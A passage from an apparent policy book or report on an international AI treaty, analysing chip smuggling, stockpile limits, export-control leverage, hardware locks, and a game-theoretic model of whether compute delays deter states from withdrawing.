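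Smuggling is another source of chips without locks, at least until every new chip has one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) explains the estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents given earlier. It combines an estimate based on chips that allegedly left legal supply chains with another based on sellers in China's grey market. Epoch AI thinks smuggling roughly tripled, from about 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025.

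Publicly alleged cases account for almost 300,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. In the largest, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment to a front company. In another, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Most of the allegations have not been tested in court, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

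The researchers had to guess what share of smuggled chips investigators find. They assumed between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, partly by comparison with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Investigators also tend to discover a scheme after the chips have gone, which is too late for an agreement that relies on early warning.

Article V of the book's draft treaty would make hoarding harder by moving nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the large data centres are. To find the rest, Scher and colleagues would combine sales records, mandatory reporting, challenge inspections, whistleblowers and measurements of power consumption. Chips in storage use no power, so inspectors would have to find them mainly through records of how many chips each factory had made and where they went. Aarne and Petrie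 propose an international registry of fabs, chips and data centres for a similar purpose. It would work well for new chips and less well for ones sold years earlier, whose owners may have lost track of them or may want to pretend they have.

The notes to Article VII discuss separate rules for military and intelligence data centres, since armies and intelligence agencies might not want them monitored. The notes add that other members might see such exceptions as unfair. An exempt military site would also be a natural place for a government to keep unlocked chips before leaving the agreement.

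Suppliers would limit stockpiles of parts by sending memory and other components in frequent batches, each enough for only a few weeks of production. The nearest nuclear precedent is Iran's 300-kilogram limit on enriched uranium, which kept its stockpile well below the amount needed for a bomb. Suppose a member's packaging plant uses parts for 250,000 accelerators a year. With one delivery a year, the member could leave with up to 250,000 sets of parts in store. Monthly deliveries would reduce that to about 21,000, well short of the 100,000 needed for the training run in the example above.

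Each delivery would also be a chance to compare the parts supplied with the accelerators produced. A plant that kept back a tenth of its memory would have to account for the difference within months. It could blame faulty packaging, which does ruin good parts. If it claimed to lose a fifth of its sets but lost only a tenth, it could hide 25,000 sets a year, or 100,000 over four years. Suppliers could prevent this by demanding the ruined parts back before sending replacements.

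However, companies hold stocks for good reason, because a plant with only a few weeks' supply of memory chips would have to stop whenever a shipment was late. Importing states would also worry that a supplier might delay deliveries to win an argument about something else. China's use of rare earth exports in its dispute over chips shows that this fear is realistic. A compromise might be to keep larger reserves on neutral territory, which a member could draw on in an emergency but not after giving notice of withdrawal.

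### Whether leverage wears itself out

Critics of export controls often argue that suppliers lose this kind of power by using it. An embargo or a lock works because a state depends on foreign chips. A government that fears being cut off will spend money to end that dependence, and will spend more each time the suppliers use their power. Eventually the suppliers have nothing important left to withhold.

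Ansari cites a game-theoretic model from *Export Controls and Strategic Adaptation in Global Supply Chains* (2026) by Yoon, Oh and colleagues, in which very strict controls speed up the rival's innovation and very lenient ones allow the rival to keep evading them. The most effective controls in the model lie between these extremes, with carefully calibrated enforcement and costs that exporting companies can bear. Park (2021) reaches a similar result in *A Model of the Chip War*, where a sanction on a key supplier encourages less productive companies to enter the market and fails unless nearly all the old and new companies cooperate. Both models show how leverage could decline, but neither can show how quickly it would do so for accelerators.

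Better evidence comes from an earlier American policy. In 2007, the US restricted exports to China of certain civilian products with military uses. Officials had listed 77 product categories but removed 18 before the rule took effect. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese companies that had imported the restricted products with companies that had imported only products in the 18 removed categories. The first group then increased its research spending by 49 per cent and its patent applications by 41 per cent relative to the second. Chinese suppliers of the restricted products more than quadrupled their patent applications in related fields.

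These results are strong evidence that controls encourage innovation, but they do not show that the companies replaced what they had lost. Their imports of the restricted products from all countries fell by 55 per cent, and a company can hold a patent without having a working product. The officials had also kept the products with more military value on the list, so the Chinese government might have favoured those fields even without the controls. Liu and colleagues found that the response came mainly from companies the state did not own, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out.

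Defenders of controls reply that China wanted self-sufficiency long before the US restricted AI chips in 2022. Its government made EUV lithography a goal in 2015, and Cornell Policy Review's *Chips and Consequences* reports that Chinese capacity for some kinds of chips grew more than four times as fast as global demand between 2015 and 2023. The government also told companies not to buy Nvidia's H20 when the US was willing to sell it, so a friendlier export policy might not have slowed China's programme much.

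The timing is less clear than this reply suggests, because China also faced foreign controls before 2022, including the 2007 rule. The most recent controls also seem to have had an effect, since the share of equipment that Chinese fabs bought from domestic companies more than tripled between 2022 and 2025. The government already wanted a domestic industry, and the controls gave companies a commercial reason to help build it.

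Huawei is the usual example of a company that recovered from sanctions. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of Western export controls during the Cold War, describes it as arguably stronger than before because of its own innovation and a wider range of products. But Huawei still produces only a small fraction of the computing capacity that Nvidia does, so a company can recover commercially while its country remains far behind.

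The same study finds that controls caused quarrels among the governments that imposed them. In the Toshiba–Kongsberg affair, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold the Soviet Union machine tools for making quieter submarine propellers. An AI agreement would have a similar weakness, because a member preparing to leave would need only one supplier willing to break the rules for a sale.

Unlike in these cases, members of an agreement would keep receiving chips unless they left. That should weaken the commercial case for domestic substitutes, since most companies would rather buy the best chips available. But with a lock in place, governments would always be aware that foreigners could switch off their data centres. Ansari expects importing states to resist such a lock, and notes that nuclear inspectors have no power to disable a country's reactors remotely. Requiring signatures from many states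 would reassure members who feared one hostile government, but not a member that already intended to break the rules.

The forecast for China's immersion lithography puts 7 nm production in about 2035. If fear of a lock made progress 49 per cent faster from now on, in line with the rise in research spending after 2007, the remaining nine years would shrink to about six, bringing the date forward to 2032. This probably overstates the effect, because extra spending rarely speeds up research in proportion and the forecast already reflects China's response to the existing controls.

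## Whether a delay of a few years is enough to deter withdrawal

A shortfall in chips deters a government from leaving an agreement only if it outweighs what the government hopes to gain. In an appendix on whether FlexHEG agreements would be stable, Aarne and Petrie model this comparison as a game between two rival states or blocs. Their game concerns secret cheating rather than open withdrawal, but the delay that a lock or an embargo would cause is easy to add.

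### A game between two rivals

Each side can keep to the agreement or defect. Once one side discovers that the other has defected, it abandons the limits too, and both race to build the most capable AI. The race may end in a catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or the loss of control over AI systems. Otherwise, one side wins and becomes dominant.

Aarne and Petrie give a working agreement a value of 1, and give both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. The side that defects first can then expect

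w · (1 − c) · p

where w is the value of winning, c is the chance of catastrophe, and p is the chance that the first defector wins if there is no catastrophe. If the result is below 1, neither side gains by defecting while the other cooperates.

In their example, winning is worth 1.5 times as much as the agreement and the chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent. The agreement is then stable as long as p is below

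1 / (1.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.74

The main text of the report rounds this to 75 per cent, at which the expected value is 1.0125 and defection is still slightly worthwhile. It also gives the value of winning as at least 1.5, but the argument needs it to be at most 1.5. The appendix wrongly gives the catastrophe risk at which nobody should ever defect as 1/w, when the formula gives 1 − 1/w. With w at 1.5, the correct figure is 33 per cent instead of 67, so the agreement is stable in more cases than the text implies. None of the three corrections changes the main conclusion.

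The 10 per cent is based on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie assume a higher figure because a race without coordination would be more dangerous, and because smaller catastrophes also count. The value of 1.5 for winning is a compromise. A state that mainly wants to keep what it has would value winning at about 1, while one that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would value it at between 2 and 10.

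The next table gives the highest chance of winning at which a state would still do better to stay.

| Value of winning | 5% catastrophe risk | 10% risk | 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 70% | 74% | 83% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 63% |
| 3 | 35% | 37% | 42% |

The value a government places on winning matters more than the risk, and is harder to estimate because it depends on that government's ambitions. The relevant risk is the one the government perceives, so leaders who dismissed warnings about AI would act as if there were no risk.

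Treating defeat as no better than catastrophe overstates the agreement's stability. Aarne and Petrie accept that states would probably rather be conquered by other humans than destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the limit on p in their example would fall from 74 to 68 per cent.

Each side must also trust the other to stay. If p is 65 per cent, defecting first is worth 0.88, which is less than 1, but the side left behind can expect only 0.47. A government that saw more than a 23 per cent chance of its rival defecting soon would do better to defect first. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, in which both players do best by cooperating but each will defect if it expects the other to.

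Delaying the defector helps deter withdrawals driven by fear of a rival. If p is below 50 per cent, the side left behind has the better odds, so this fear no longer gives a state any reason to go first.

### Adding the delay

Suppose that a state would have a 90 per cent chance of winning if it could leave with all its chips working, because it had prepared well. If every h years of delay halve that chance, then after a delay of d years

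p = 0.9 · 2^(−d/h)

The next table shows how much a state would have to value winning before it chose to leave, calculated with this formula and with the catastrophe risk held at 10 per cent. The delays are recovery times from the previous section, with a two-year midpoint for a state whose fabs are behind the frontier.

| Delay | Chance of winning halves every year | Chance halves every three years |
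|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 7 months (leading fabs at home) | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 years (fabs behind the frontier) | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| 3 years | 9.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 years (no chip industry) | Over 1,000 | 12 |

Nobody has measured how quickly a delay reduces the chance of winning, so these results are only illustrative. If the chance halves every year, a three-year delay deters almost any government. If it takes three years to halve, the same delay deters only a government with fairly modest ambitions. A seven-month delay may not deter even a state that values winning at 1.5, which is a problem because the states with leading fabs are also the most likely to win. The ten-year row matters less, since a state with no chip industry would be very unlikely to start with a 90 per cent chance of winning.

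The formula also holds only if the other members use the delay. If they stay under their cap, the departing state has no competitor, and a three-year wait only postpones its victory. To prevent that, they would have to resume their own development or stop the state with sanctions or force. Deterrence depends partly on a threat to restart the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

In the model, this threat is credible. If the departing state has only a 20 per cent chance of winning, the others have an 80 per cent chance, and racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to them, slightly more than the agreement was. But a bloc that can switch off its rival's chips whenever it likes could start the race itself with the same 80 per cent chance of winning. Its control over the chips keeps the rival in the agreement but gives the bloc a reason to defect.

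### Verification or binding rules

Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of FlexHEG agreement. In a verification-based agreement, the chips can run anything, and members use the hardware to prove they are following the rules. A state that breaks the rules faces retaliation by the others. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips refuse to run forbidden work.

Aarne and Petrie think verification would probably be more stable than a ruleset, even though no member can suddenly abandon a ruleset. Under verification, a side that discovers cheating can immediately turn its own unrestricted chips to the same work, so the cheater's chance of winning stays close to 50 per cent. Under a ruleset, a state that secretly learned to bypass its own locks would be racing against rivals whose chips were still restricted. Those rivals would need time to remove the restrictions, and the cheater could refuse to sign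 any update that unlocked their chips.

The size of the lead would depend on how the chips were freed. If engineers had to tamper with each chip by hand, defection would be slow and limited, but exploiting a software or firmware flaw might free a very large number of chips almost at once.

This argument is compatible with the idea that locks deter withdrawal, because the two concern different events. A lock weakens a state that leaves while the lock still works, but strengthens a state that has already broken it. The table compares these two cases with a verification agreement, using invented chances of winning and a 10 per cent catastrophe risk. The last two columns give the expected value of defecting, where a value above 1 means that a state gains by defecting.

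| Situation | Chance that the defector wins | Winning worth 1.5 | Winning worth 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification, with a quick response | 55% | 0.74 | 1.24 |
| Lock that holds | 20% | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Lock that the defector has secretly broken | 90% | 1.22 | 2.03 |

Verification is enough to deter a state with modest ambitions from withdrawing, whatever it discovers in its laboratories, but only a working lock will deter a state that badly wants to win.

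Averaging the two rows for locks would be a mistake, because a state knows whether it has found a flaw. It will stay in the agreement until it finds one, and then leave with a 90 per cent chance of winning. For a state with a 10 per cent chance of finding a flaw, the average chance of winning is 27 per cent, which makes the agreement look safer than it is.

Letting the innocent side unlock its own chips as soon as it detects a violation is the obvious remedy, but it is hard to arrange with only two blocs, because a bloc that can unlock its chips after a violation can also do so when there hasn't been one. Waiting for the ruleset to expire would not help, since expired chips shut down or fall back to a narrow set of uses. A neutral inspectorate could hold the deciding signature if both blocs trusted it. In an agreement with many members, those that remained could sign a new ruleset without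 the defector.

A serious drawback of verification is that members hold large stocks of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapses, they can all start the forbidden work immediately. Aarne and Petrie point out that this greater danger might discourage defection, because it raises c. But if the agreement collapsed anyway, the result would be worse, and a government that underestimated the danger would not be discouraged.

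They also say a ruleset would be safer if a state could gain a decisive advantage, or do catastrophic damage, within hours of breaking the rules, because the others would have no time to retaliate. In April 2025 they did not find this particularly plausible. Models have become much more capable since then, so the judgement needs regular review.

### What three years cost when AI improves quickly

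The faster AI improves, the further a state falls behind while it waits for chips. Epoch AI (2026) combines benchmark results into a capabilities index. The best score on this index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

At 14 points a year, a three-year delay leaves a state 42 points behind. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so the state would have a model at 132. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives scores, apparently on the same scale, of 127 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 149 for its later reasoning model o3. The state's model would thus be slightly better than GPT-4o while its rivals had Fable 5.2. At the slower rate of 6 points a year, its model would score 156, ahead of o3.

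Progress may now be faster than either rate. OpenAI has published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, a measure of how badly each predicts text it has not seen, in this case text from OpenAI's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A three-year delay would mean missing a fall of 0.07 at the old rate and 0.47 at the new one.

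The new rate may not last three years. The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining (the stage in which a model learns to predict text) for about two years. When it solved the problem, it gained the benefits of two years of research and unused computing power all at once. If so, the jump is mostly a delayed gain, and extrapolating it would overstate how much is lost by waiting. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, also reports the researcher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

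Pretraining is also only part of how models improve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, although they are 22 points apart. Mowshowitz finds little difference in pretraining even between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

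This is useful to a departing state, because a lock disables its chips but leaves it with copies of its models. It could keep improving an old model through reinforcement learning on whatever chips still worked. This training also takes a lot of computing, so the state would progress more slowly than its rivals.

AI's growing role in research could make a delay much more damaging. Anthropic wrote in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. At double speed, a three-year delay means missing six years of progress at the old pace. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within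 a year, and a state three years from having chips could not compete at all.

Governments might not know which of these rates applied. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure. All the rates also come from companies that were competing without a cap. Members of an agreement that restrained AI would be improving their models more slowly, so a state that left would fall behind at these rates only after the remaining members had resumed competing without a cap.

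Fast progress also raises the value of winning. A government that thought the winner would get superintelligence might put w at 10 instead of 1.5. In the earlier table, a three-year delay would then be slightly too short to deter it, even if its chance of winning halved every year.

### Getting more out of fewer chips

A state that has lost most of its chips can try to use the rest more efficiently, but recent growth in the world's capacity to run AI models overstates how much this would help. In one year, capacity for AI agents grew 4.6-fold, while capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold (Li, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*). The index behind the first figure measures memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic speed (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). The gain therefore came from buying more and better hardware, which a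 state under embargo cannot do.

Software could still increase the output of existing chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) describes methods of getting more text from the same chips, such as chunked prefill. Reading prompts mainly needs arithmetic, while writing answers mainly needs fast memory, so chunked prefill keeps both in use by having the chips start reading the next prompts while they are still writing earlier answers. By Epoch AI's idealised figures, this can raise output by up to two-thirds.

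The other method, speculative decoding, uses a small model to guess the next few words and the large model to check them all in one pass. It raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. Since it helps only when memory speed limits output, it should suit chips with slow memory, such as Huawei's Ascend 950PR.

But most large providers probably use speculative decoding already, and a state that used it before leaving could not gain from it again. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows 3.4-fold a year as companies install more and better chips. At that rate, the members would have 39 times as much capacity after three years, and doubling the output of each old chip would barely narrow the gap.

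Prices give a rough idea of how quickly all these improvements add up. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) used archived price lists and benchmark scores to estimate that the price customers pay for AI of constant quality fell by 0.73 log points a year, or about 52 per cent. At that rate, the same money would buy almost nine times as much after three years.

If better software explained the whole fall in price, the imagined state, left with about 11 per cent of its computing power, could restore its old level of service in about three years. But some of the fall must come from cheaper hardware or lower profit margins. Zhu's estimate also moved by 0.49 log points a year when he excluded benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use more text per task, so a state that needed completed tasks rather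 than a fixed amount of text might gain much less.

Efficiency gains in training are less evenly spread. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new algorithms help little in small training runs and more in large ones. In his invented example, a design that uses only part of the model for each word multiplies efficiency by 1.1 in a small run and by four in a run 100,000 times larger. A state short of chips would then benefit less from the same published research.

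A government that withdrew could avoid part of the delay by concentrating its country's chips on one training project. Epoch AI finds that the leading AI companies do not use much of the world's computing power, so the government could take over chips that other businesses were using, though this would harm those businesses.

A state might not need to train a new model if it could download one. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the best models with freely available weights were about four months behind the best closed ones. While that remains true, a state could go three years without new chips and still get new models, as long as it had enough working chips to run them. An agreement that limited frontier development would probably restrict such releases too.

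### AI and the speed of building chips

AI might also shorten the delay itself by speeding up the design of fabs and lithography machines. If it makes a fraction s of the work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, a project that would have taken T years takes

T · (1 − s + s/k)

If a newcomer needs seven years to reach volume production with a new process, and AI makes half of that work three times as fast, production starts after 4.7 years. Even if that half took no time, the other half would still take 3.5 years.

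Simulation, software and defect analysis probably belong in the faster half. Construction and experiments on wafers, which still have to pass through a fab, do not. Lorica reports that OpenAI's chief scientist expects a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. Researchers can test new algorithms on chips they already have, so algorithms are likely to improve faster than lithography machines.

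The state would also need computing power to run its AI engineers while most of its chips were locked. Its rivals could run far more AI engineers and improve their own fabs.

### States that do not want to win

Some governments might leave because they resent foreign control over their data centres, or fear that the other members will one day switch those data centres off. The defection model is little help in understanding such governments, because they would not be leaving to gain an AI lead.

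A state's fear that the others will switch off its chips is a weak reason to leave an agreement suddenly, because leaving causes the same loss. If its stock is capped at 1 million H100-equivalents, it loses all 1 million whether it leaves now or the others cut it off in three years. It does better to stay unless it is almost certain that they will cut it off.

The choice is different if the state's stock is growing 2.5-fold a year, from 1 million units now to 15.6 million in three years. A 6.4 per cent chance of losing the larger stock then is, on average, as large a loss as losing 1 million units now. A government that fears a cut-off therefore has good reason to leave early, or never to join. Making the chips harder to replace would not keep this government in, because a longer recovery would worsen a future cut-off and a withdrawal today in the same proportion. A cap on the stock would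 help more. If a war or a serious dispute made a cut-off certain, the state would lose almost nothing extra by withdrawing.

Other states might leave because the agreement seemed unfair. Aarne and Petrie's value of 1 for cooperation assumes that both sides benefit about equally. If a state thought the agreement kept it in an inferior position and valued staying at only 0.7, it would need only a 52 per cent chance of winning to leave, instead of 74 per cent.

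Concessions have the opposite effect. A leading state with an 80 per cent chance of winning a race could expect a payoff of 1.08 from it, so its rival would have to make the agreement worth more than that to the leader, perhaps by offering better terms on trade or security. Concessions would also help reduce resentment, which a longer delay might increase.

Aarne and Petrie suggest reassuring states that fear a shutdown by making the fallback rules for expired chips a baseline that nobody could revoke, which they compare to a bill of rights. Hospitals and businesses could then keep most of their AI services whatever the other members decided, while a state racing to develop AI would still lose the large research projects it wants. They expect this baseline to be very difficult to build into early versions of the hardware.
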